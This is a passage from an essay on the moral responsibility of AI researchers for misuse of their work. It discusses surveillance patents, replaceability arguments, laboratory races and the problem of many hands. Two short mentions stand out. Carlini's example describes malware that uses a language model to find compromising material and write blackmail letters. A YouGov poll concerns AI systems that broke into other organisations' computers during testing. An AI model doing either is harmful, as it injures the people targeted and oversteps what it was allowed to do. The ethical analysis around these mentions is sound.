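The best evidence on published methods comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* in *Nature* in 2025. According to the press release on Nature Asia (2025), they analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

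The researchers read the sample themselves. They searched the rest by computer for surveillance words from a list they had drawn up, according to 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covers an earlier version of the study with about half as many patents. Only 1% of the papers and patents in that version's sample were explicitly limited to things other than humans.

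These numbers have limits. Extracting data about people is not the same as spying on them, and a car that detects a pedestrian to stop for her also extracts data about her. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, answered that such cars still record people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. That is a fair point about footage, but counting such cars makes "surveillance" a very wide category. The number of patents found also depends on the search terms. A fivefold rise in the number of papers need not mean a fivefold rise in their share, since a conference can accept more papers overall. And a patent may cite a paper without relying on it much, or may never lead to a product.

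A researcher therefore cannot learn from the study whether her paper will help a particular police force. The study does give her good reason to expect surveillance as a type of use, especially if her paper is about recognising faces or following people through a crowd. As the canal example showed, this may be enough, because a person can be negligent about a type of harm without knowing the details. A researcher who wrote such a paper in 1992 could say that nobody had studied how this work was used, but that is no longer true, and the patents that cite earlier papers are public. Some researchers can also ask their colleagues, since Microsoft produced the most research of this kind, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works.

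The vocabulary of the field may have made the pattern harder to notice. Computer-vision papers often use "object" for anything a program detects in an image, including a person. Myra Cheng, another of the researchers, told 404 Media that this makes it easier to separate a method from its effects on people. It would be unfair to accuse a researcher of hiding something for following this convention, but the convention is a poor excuse for individual researchers if it keeps the whole field from noticing the pattern.

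The study also suggests that "misuse" is not quite the right word. A company that patents a way of tracking shoppers may be acting lawfully and using the research in a way that the researchers would recognise at once. If that use is wrong, they cannot say that someone perverted their work.

### Carlini's scale from hammers to uranium

Foreseeing misuse cannot by itself make a manufacturer responsible for it, because then nobody could sell kitchen knives. Knife manufacturers know that some customers will use their products to stab people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, and that it would still be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible.

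Carlini uses similar examples. He would never restrict access to hammers, or to debuggers, which help programmers find faults in software but also help attackers exploit them. But he does not think just anyone should be allowed to enrich uranium in a garage. Uranium is also "just a tool", as he says, but it can do so much harm that almost everyone accepts restrictions on it. In November 2025 language models still felt like tools to him, though he said it would be irresponsible to promise never to class them with weapons. He also disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the models' success.

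A tool's place on this scale depends partly on how much harm it can do, which includes the number of victims as well as the worst single case. A man with a hammer has to attack people one at a time. Carlini describes malware that could use a language model to read every file on a victim's computer, find evidence of an affair or a lie on a CV, and write a blackmail letter based on it. A human blackmailer could do this better, but not to a million people. Surveillance used to be limited in the same way, because following one person around a city took several people, and this protected almost everyone else.

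It also matters how much the tool adds to what its users could already do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, define marginal risk as the additional risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and other technology. In earlier work with a larger group, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.

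Such judgements about a model's place on the scale go out of date quickly. Carlini cites CyberGym, a test published in 2025 in which models look for known vulnerabilities in about a thousand programs. The best model found about 13% of them when the test came out, while a model available that November found 66% when given thirty attempts. The extra attempts raise the later model's score, but an attacker can also make many attempts and can easily tell when one has worked.

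Carlini has heard that a specialist in biology could probably make a dangerous virus, and says that society relies on such specialists having also learned why they should not. Unlike a hammer, which people could always use without training, a model might remove this safeguard by guiding an untrained person through the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this case. They argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, keeping the cells alive and spreading the result. They disagree with Carlini mainly on the factual question of whether a model can help an untrained person with the hard parts. If it can, the model is much closer to uranium than to a debugger, but not if it only repeats what a search engine would find.

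Biologists have tried to mark off the most dangerous end of the scale with the term "dual-use research of concern", which is narrower than dual use in general. The definition that Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe as the most widely accepted comes from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that others could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes much ordinary biology.

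The distinction became urgent when scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They said in their 2005 paper that historical curiosity had motivated them, and added at a late stage that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. After virologists made bird flu spread between mammals, journals delayed the virologists' papers by a few months, and the US government froze funding for such work until 2017.

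Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply the idea to AI, and they adapt the seven categories that an American advisory board drew up for biology. Research that makes a vaccine less effective, for instance, becomes research that makes fact-checking and other countermeasures against generated text less effective. They conclude that powerful generative AI research, including work on language models, should count as research of concern. This seems too broad. They use the example of a kitchen knife to show that a possible bad use is not enough, but a category that covers nearly all work on powerful models does not separate research that could merely be misused from research that is unusually dangerous. The category would be more useful if it were limited to research on particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen.

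Carlini recommends writing down in advance what one would do if a model could do a certain thing. For example, he supports releasing models openly as long as they cannot easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Writing down the threshold makes it harder to move later, when an impressive model is ready and the researchers want to publish. His example sets a very high threshold, though, and a researcher who adopted only that one would have no plan for fraud or surveillance. The method also depends on somebody checking whether the model has crossed the threshold.

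### Defences that the developer cannot build

A careful builder might accept all this and still deny that she is the right person to prevent misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for this view. Their central example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only say that a deadline is approaching and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too.

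The example is strong because it applies even to a well-made model. Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests, and better training might make the refusals harder to evade, but training cannot reveal a purpose that the user keeps hidden. Disinformation is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

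They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured has agreed. A model can still refuse all requests for nude images, and they think this is often worth doing, because honest users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails. So a developer who cannot see the context can sometimes still refuse a whole class of requests without honest users losing too much.

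The title *AI safety is not a model property* may therefore be slightly misleading. In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with most of this, since they say that training models to refuse has some use. Their argument is also weaker for a model that carries out a whole attack, from choosing the victim to taking over the account, because it has far more of the context than a model that writes a single email. An attacker can try to hide the purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, but he then loses some of the convenience that made the model attractive.

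The developer may also lack context because of how she chose to release the model. A company that hosts its model can review an account's past requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because by then the user may have made hundreds of requests and investigators may already have found the attack. They want everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A laboratory that uploads the weights gives up the ability to review requests, and even if its licence forbids certain uses, it will not see who violates the terms.

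People who did not build the model pay most of the cost of downstream defences. Email providers have to improve their filters, and everyone has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses, morally ought to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones, although no legal tool yet exists to make them do so. Their essay therefore supports the disclaimer only in part, even though it moves many of the defences away from developers.

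Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to look for misuse so that other people can prepare for it. If a model can help with every stage of a cyberattack, the people who defend networks need to know early. But a developer has little reason to find out. She can train a model to stop giving an embarrassing answer, whereas if she discovers that criminals can use its ordinary abilities in ways she cannot prevent, she has to admit that she is knowingly releasing a model that can help them. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders lead the search. A developer who turns those outsiders away, and later says that she could not have foreseen the harm, has kept herself ignorant, which is close to what Douglas means by negligence.

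## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

A developer who has released a dangerous model may say that a rival would soon have released one like it. Geoffrey Hinton said something similar about his life's work in May 2023. He regretted it because of how people could misuse AI, according to Fortune (2023), but told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

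Hinton was looking back. Other researchers use the same thought to decide what to do next, as the doctoral student Elliot did when carrying on with work that Elliot expected to be harmful. Written out, the replaceability argument looks like this:

1. If the researcher refuses, someone else will build the system.
2. The other person's system will arrive just as soon, and will be just as good and just as safe.
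3. A researcher is responsible only for the difference that her choice makes.
4. So she is not responsible for what the system does.

The argument that someone else would build the system anyway relies on factual claims about the researcher's replacement, which she could in principle check. It also assumes that she is responsible only for the difference her participation makes. That is a moral claim, and she could reject it even if an identical replacement were available.

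As a general rule, the fact that someone else would do a harmful thing anyway does not excuse doing it. If a hitman is about to shoot someone and a bystander shoots the victim a second earlier, the bystander has made almost no difference but has still committed murder. The example comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation promoted the replaceability argument when it started, and sometimes used it as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it apologised for not correcting this sooner.

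A defender can answer that the bystander intends a death, whereas an AI researcher does not intend anyone to commit fraud. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) relies on this distinction to exclude hitmen when he defends taking morally controversial but well-paid jobs in order to give the money away. He thinks a trader whose speculation hurts poor people as a side effect can be justified if she does less damage than her replacement would have, or if her donations do much more good than her trading does harm. The moral claim is more plausible when limited to side effects.

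However, if the argument that someone else would build the system reduces researchers' blame, it also reduces their credit, as the argument about users' free acts did. MacAskill imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

### George and the zealous chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of this problem in 1973. In it, a chemist named George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job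 will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster. He admits that he wants George partly because the other man alarms him.

George therefore has a stronger reason to accept than Hinton's excuse provides, since refusing would make things worse. To a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's happiness, it seems obvious that he should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would progress more slowly.

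Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He believed each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's. George has also built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

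The obvious objection is that George is being squeamish while other people bear the consequences. Anyone killed by the zealous chemist's weapons will not care that George kept his integrity. Williams replied that this treats George's reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other people's suffering, while George experiences it as a judgement that the work is wrong. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the judgement is correct.

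Williams also did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and if he refuses, soldiers will shoot all twenty. MacAskill points out that Williams supposed Jim probably should shoot. One difference between the two cases is that the prisoners are standing in front of Jim, whereas George would be protecting unknown people from weapons that may never exist. Most AI researchers are more like George in this respect. A researcher would be more like Jim if she knew that her replacement planned to remove a particular safeguard next week.

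MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George, but argues that people who lack George's commitments, or whose commitments rest on a mistake, have no reason of integrity to refuse. He mentions Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. It would be strange to accuse Engels of lacking integrity. This also limits Williams's argument as a guide to AI. If integrity is the only reason to refuse, it applies only to researchers who already have scruples, and we can't use it to judge whether the work itself is wrong.

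### Glover on side effects

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) worries that the weapons scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, would cover too many other acts. A contract killer could use it too, since somebody will always be willing to take the job. But Glover also thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences will find the excuse very hard to refute.

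Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but this scientist proposes only to take a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position did the same, the outcome would be no worse than if they all refused. Glover credits the philosopher David Lyons with this point. One could insist on describing the scientist's choice simply as working on chemical weapons, but Glover warns that ignoring what others will actually do can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed may be destroyed.

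Glover has a better chance of answering the scientist if he counts the side effects of the scientist's choice. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. If he refuses on principle, he may also slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. After refusing, he can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.

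Taking the job can also affect the scientist himself. He might take it in order to work as slowly as he can without being sacked. MacAskill admires Oskar Schindler for running his factories inefficiently for the Nazis while using the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Glover points out that such a plan requires constant lying, and that a person who lies all day at work may find it hard to stop elsewhere. Schindler's success doesn't show that many people could carry out such a plan, and an AI researcher who intends to be a restraining influence may end up just doing her job well.

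Side effects do not always rule out taking the job. Glover would accept the excuse that someone else would do the work from a scientist whom nobody listens to, and who has a large family and almost no chance of other work. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks we can admire someone who follows this principle and still think they chose wrongly, because their refusal to take part may harm other people.

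He adds, partly as a joke, that when the excuse is sound, we should sometimes avoid saying so in print. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. This is a serious problem for AI, where the argument is already popular. A researcher usually has to judge for herself whether she is replaceable, and a large salary may depend on her answer.

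### Calculating a delay

A researcher is rarely replaceable in exactly the way the argument assumes. Her departure will usually delay the project a little, and her replacement will be somewhat more or less careful than she was. These effects can offset each other.

Suppose a researcher is thinking of leaving a team whose model fraudsters will use. The numbers here are invented. Her departure would delay the model by 5 days. Safety work continues and banks improve their defences during the delay, so each day spares 10 people from losing their savings. But honest users also have to wait, including some who needed help that week, and we treat this harm as equivalent to 4 victims a day. Her replacement is less careful and would leave a weakness in the model that causes 100 extra victims.

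The net number of victims she prevents by leaving is the delay, multiplied by the daily gain minus the daily cost, minus the extra victims:

5 × (10 − 4) − 100 = −70

By leaving, she would make things worse by the equivalent of 70 victims. If the delay were 20 days, she would make things better by 20. The break-even point is just under 17 days. The verdict also changes with the other numbers:

| Invented case | Delay in days | Victims spared per day | Cost of waiting per day | Extra victims due to replacement | Net effect of leaving |
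|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 10 | 4 | 100 | −70 |
| Longer delay | 20 | 10 | 4 | 100 | +20 |
| More careful replacement | 5 | 10 | 4 | 10 | +20 |
| Longer delay, little safety work | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100 | −140 |

When little safety work happens during the delay, a longer delay makes matters worse, because honest users wait longer for the model and get almost no added safety. This could happen if the people who work on safety need the new model to study it. Glover's point about alternative work could instead reverse the result of the starting case. If the researcher spent the next year improving the banks' defences and spared another 90 people, leaving would come out ahead by 20 people.

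*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement, because one departure sets off a chain of others. If a researcher leaves a laboratory and it replaces her with someone who was designing a better spam filter, someone else has to design the filter or it doesn't get built. The loss may therefore appear in a different organisation, where the researcher who left will never see it.

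Nobody knows these numbers precisely enough to trust the answer when it is close to zero. The calculation is still useful because a researcher who says "someone else would do it" has to estimate how soon and how carefully. She should suspect bias if her estimate of the replacement's carelessness rises with her pay. Williams would object that the calculation gives victims of her mistakes the same weight as victims of her replacement's. Someone who agrees with him could give more weight to the researcher's own victims, which would weaken the case for staying.

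### Whether anyone could take her place

MacAskill expects employers to refill lucrative jobs quickly, because more people want them than can have them. But having many applicants doesn't mean that the next best is nearly as good as the best. 80,000 Hours reports that organisations often find it hard to hire, that the best candidate is often a much better fit than the next, and that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. It concludes that someone's true impact may be much smaller than it looks, or only somewhat smaller. If a researcher's work appears to do a large amount of harm, the true harm could be half that and still be large.

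The replaceability argument is probably close to true for an ordinary engineering job at a famous AI laboratory, but it is much weaker for the few people who can make a very large training run succeed. A company that pays someone many times an ordinary salary presumably believes it can't easily get the same work from someone else. Such a researcher may be right that the company overpays her, but if she accepts the salary on the grounds that she is exceptional, she can't consistently excuse her work by saying that anyone could do it.

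Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done his work does not fit his own career well. For much of it, most AI researchers thought that neural networks, his speciality, were a poor bet, so few people were ready to take his place. Somebody might well have developed the same ideas once computers became fast enough to show that they worked. The excuse is therefore more plausible over thirty years than over five, and a five-year delay could matter a great deal to people preparing laws or defences.

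The copies of GPT-2 seem to support replaceability, but the people who made them knew it could be done and had OpenAI's paper to work from. A quick copy shows that a rival could follow, not that the rival would have got there just as soon if nobody had gone first. This difference matters most for people at the front of a field.

Laboratories are harder to replace than most of their staff. Few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so if one decides not to train a model, a noticeable share of the possible builders is gone. The effect will still be small if the next laboratory is only weeks behind, so a laboratory that claims to be replaceable should be able to say which rival would replace it, and when.

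Arms exporters also tend to assume that another supplier would replace them. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen, a political theorist at the University of Essex, uses the term "inconsequence argument" for politicians' claim that selling weapons to an oppressive government can be permissible because its victims end up no worse off than without the sale. He argues that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. Buyers of weapons and users of AI differ in many ways, but in both cases the existence of another supplier doesn't prove that it would have delivered the same thing.

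### Careful people building dangerous systems

George's older colleague told him that someone worse would do the work. In AI, people use this argument to justify starting laboratories. In a 2015 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has similarly justified training some of the most capable models by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, laboratories that focus on safety should be at the frontier.

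This is a better argument than the plain excuse. A careful laboratory can test its models longer and do safety research that requires access to the newest ones. It can also show customers and governments that precautions are affordable. If careful people all stay away, careless people will set the industry's habits. Glover's example of a country that disarms is a reasonable warning against assuming that unilateral restraint must be safe because it is admirable.

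British politicians have made a similar case for selling arms to Saudi Arabia. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* takes seriously the claim that such sales can be "morally permissible, even laudable". Calling them laudable goes beyond the excuse that a rival would do it anyway, because someone who says that a rival would do it worse is asking for some credit and not just to avoid blame.

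George's position differs from that of someone founding an AI laboratory, however. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes it, the zealous chemist does not get it. When the founder opens her laboratory, her careless rival stays in business, and the added competition may lead it to spend more and test less. She has to show that her good influence on the rival outweighs this effect, and not only that she is more careful.

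Glover describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects how the next person chooses. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, a laboratory that joins the race because its rivals are racing gives them another reason to hurry, and their hurry then seems to confirm that it was right to join. Each laboratory can also sincerely believe that it is the careful one. If five laboratories reason this way, all five may build faster than any of them thinks is safe, even though each correctly predicted what the others would do. An agreement to slow down together could stop the spiral, but no laboratory can make that agreement alone.

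The founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic fits this reply, since worry about existing laboratories helped lead to two more. It also fits the defenders' account, because new companies with less interest in safety might have entered such a profitable industry anyway. We can't tell from the order of events which account is right.

Someone who joins an existing laboratory is closer to George, because she does fill a vacancy. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* says that such a job is the best way for some people to do good, but that some of these roles may be extremely harmful. It advises judging both the role and the company, and being willing to leave, and it bases this advice partly on surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more hostile to taking these jobs.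 It argues that no laboratory has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher would probably not improve the odds much, and that a binding agreement may stop her from taking what she learns about safety elsewhere.

The claim about one more researcher is not enough to support the post's conclusion. A researcher who is too replaceable to make a laboratory much safer may also be too replaceable to make it much more dangerous. But the post also says that the leading laboratories spend most of their resources on making models more capable. If so, a new employee may well end up doing that work whatever she hoped to do, and the job matters more than who takes it. Someone hired to find faults before release has a better claim to be a careful George than someone hired to make training faster.

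Better evidence about how competitors respond to careful laboratories could narrow the disagreement. If careful laboratories speed up the race, their launches should lead competitors to release sooner and shorten tests, and internal emails might show why. If they improve the industry, competitors should copy their precautions, even the expensive ones, before any law requires it. Personnel records would help settle whether an individual researcher would be replaced, since they show how long posts stay empty and who the second-choice candidates were.

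How a careful laboratory acts when a rival is about to overtake it is also evidence of how careful it is. If it releases an untested model to stay ahead, it has done what it said a careless laboratory would do. A researcher who joined to prevent such releases should decide beforehand which ones would make her leave. Otherwise, she can always use the next rival to justify staying.

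## What one contributor among thousands answers for

A researcher who stays at her laboratory shares the work with hundreds or thousands of other people. If their model does harm that careful people would have prevented, somebody was presumably careless, but it may be hard to say who, and nearly everyone on the project can truthfully point to someone else. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he was writing about government.

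Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted each official to answer for what she personally caused and chose. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) shows how this might work for an oil spill. An executive may have contributed less to the spill than the workers on the rig, but he may still be one of its most important causes if he neglected a duty. He can't plead ignorance if he should have expected crews in a hurry to skip procedures. If he says he had no choice, he usually did have alternatives but disliked them.

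Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. We may be able to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions even if we cannot name anyone who caused "the environmental damage". Similarly, even if nobody at an AI laboratory caused a fraud, somebody there may have cancelled the test that would have shown how easily the model could help with one.

Even so, Thompson thinks a disaster can exceed everything for which we can fairly blame individuals. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such claims too hasty and attribute them mainly to the methods philosophers use. A simpler reply is that blame need not match the size of the harm. If a man who lives alone falls asleep with a cigarette and burns down his street, he is guilty of a moment's carelessness with terrible results, and we would not think any blame was left unassigned.

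### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first was "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a system. The second was the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard. The third was blaming the computer itself, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth was that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the list for machine learning.

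Machine learning divides the work among even more people. One group may choose the data and the task, and another may train many versions of the model and keep the one with the best score. The second group's choice can amplify a bias in the data. Most developers also rely on toolkits and pre-trained models from large technology companies. A small company might download BERT, the language model mentioned earlier, and fine-tune it to sort job applications. BERT's makers designed it for many purposes but may never have considered this one. If the fine-tuned model treats some applicants unfairly, the company may be at fault for not checking, but Cooper and colleagues think that BERT's makers may share the blame if they did not specify its intended use clearly enough. Many people also worked on BERT, so the same problem arises in dividing the blame among them.

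Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say that this was one of the six errors expected in every hundred cases. They may be right, but they could say the same if they had carelessly trained it on data from the wrong patients.

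These barriers make it harder to discover who was at fault and hold that person accountable, but they do not show that nobody was at fault. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through pre-trained models as a technical challenge that people can address. A laboratory could make tracing easier by recording who made which decision, although the records might embarrass the people who would have to keep them.

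### Engineers who look up and down the chain

Software developers divide large programs into modules, separate parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. David Parnas, who later resigned from the missile-shield panel, helped establish the practice with his 1972 work on "information hiding". Nobody could build a large system if everyone had to understand all of it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, investigated whether working in modules also affects what engineers feel responsible for.

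In one study, researchers interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, mostly for about an hour each. All but one were men. They worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, at eight companies and three universities and on six open-source projects. They discussed the ethics assessments that companies ask staff to complete, and whether others could use the participants' own projects in worrying ways. Participants regularly acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought it was the job of someone outside their own team to deal with it.

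An academic who had invented a general method for optimising models said his only concerns about its use were the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and has a customer who uses one to make gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because others had written it. He also did not expect to deal with bias in the output, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

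People closer to the client may not accept that responsibility either. A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Each of these men had a sensible reason for leaving the problem to someone else, but if everyone in the chain reasons this way, nobody may deal with it.

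The translation engineer assumed that his client would know about bias. This is risky, because the client may know less than he does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, explains that suppliers may keep their knowledge of risks confidential, and that some risks appear only when a customer combines several components. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus argue that modularity splits up the knowledge people would need to think about ethics. An engineer may be right that he can't answer a question about harm, but he can often tell the next person what he does know.

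Some participants had more control than the modular picture suggests. One described how his team removed parts of a tool that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds faces in an image, into face recognition, which identifies them. Others could still train a recognition system themselves, but it would take more work. The only woman in the study watched a client's videos of garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The client wanted software to track their movements, and she worried that it would report them for resting. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away.

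Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how many reason this way. The best evidence on that comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent to nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, and it suggests that disclaiming responsibility is a minority view. But people who care about responsibility were probably more likely to answer, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

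Asked for their greatest worry about AI, nearly a quarter of the researchers surveyed mentioned some form of bad use, such as crime or uncritical reliance. Only 3% mentioned irresponsibility by developers or users. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers wanted the public involved downstream rather than upstream.

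These answers are compatible, because "the people who create AI systems" is ambiguous. A junior researcher can agree that these people should answer for the consequences while thinking of her company's executives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has the same ambiguity. The experts gave developers of general-purpose models the highest responsibility for addressing nearly all of 24 risks, including malicious use, and gave users at most a moderate share, but these developers are usually companies.

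When YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. The question concerned accidents in testing, not misuse by customers. Because it asked only who bore the most responsibility, people who chose the company may still think that an engineer bears some.

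### Dividing one harm among 1,000 people

In an invented case, 1,000 people contributed to a model, and fraudsters used it to steal the savings of 200 victims. To meet a deadline, a manager had cancelled a planned test that would have exposed a weakness and spared 100 of them. A director then approved the release, though refusing would have spared all 200. (We ignore what a rival might have released instead.) An engineer cleaned some of the training data, but the fraud would have been just as successful without her work. The table shows how many victims each person would answer for under three simple rules.

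| | Equal division | Difference made | Full responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | 0.2 | 0 | 200 |
| **Manager** | 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| **Director** | 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total for all 1,000, if the others made no difference** | 200 | 300 | 200,000 |

Equal division gives the right total, but it treats the engineer and the manager alike. It also makes each person's share depend on whom we count. If we add 9,000 people who labelled data for a few cents an item, everyone's share falls to 0.02 victims, although the manager has done nothing to deserve the reduction.

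Counting the difference each person made distinguishes the manager from the engineer. The total of 300 is not a problem in itself, because the manager and the director could each have protected some of the same victims. But the rule fails when two people each do enough to cause the harm. If two managers had separately cancelled the test, neither would have made a difference, because the other's cancellation was enough, so under the rule neither would be responsible. Thompson follows H. L. A. Hart and Antony Honoré in counting each as a cause, because each cancellation would have been necessary for the outcome without the other. For a similar reason, he rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If it cleared one person, it would clear all the others in turn.

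If two people plan and carry out a murder together, each is guilty of a whole murder, not half of one. Holding everyone fully responsible is more plausible in that case because they share a plan and both know what it is. The same rule sounds absurd when the total comes to 200,000 victims, and it is unfair to the engineer, who may not have known about the test.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each of 1,000 torturers has one victim and turns a switch 1,000 times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

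In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, a thousand torturers each increase every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount, and together they cause severe pain. If people answer only for the perceptible difference they make, none of these torturers has done wrong, which can't be right. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

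Equal division seems better, but only because there are as many victims as torturers. Each torturer answers for a thousandth of the pain of 1,000 people, which is one victim's worth. If all 1,000 tortured one man, each would answer for a thousandth of his torture, which sounds like a minor assault. They could then halve their shares by recruiting another 1,000 torturers, even though the man would suffer as much as before.

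Equal division can also mislead people who want to do good. In another of Parfit's cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Under equal division, you get credit for 25 lives if you stay and only ten if you go, yet 110 people live if you go and 100 if you stay. The difference you make is what matters here, so it would be a mistake to respond to the torturers case by ignoring differences altogether.

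The example of the torturers refutes the claim that one contributor is always too small to matter, but it does not show that the engineer who cleaned the data did wrong. The torturers know that their acts together produce only pain, while she and her colleagues are producing a model that may help far more people than it harms. She would be much more like a torturer if the team were building a system to find dissidents for a secret police force. She could not then excuse herself by saying that the system would have found the same dissidents without her.

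### Complicity in a joint project

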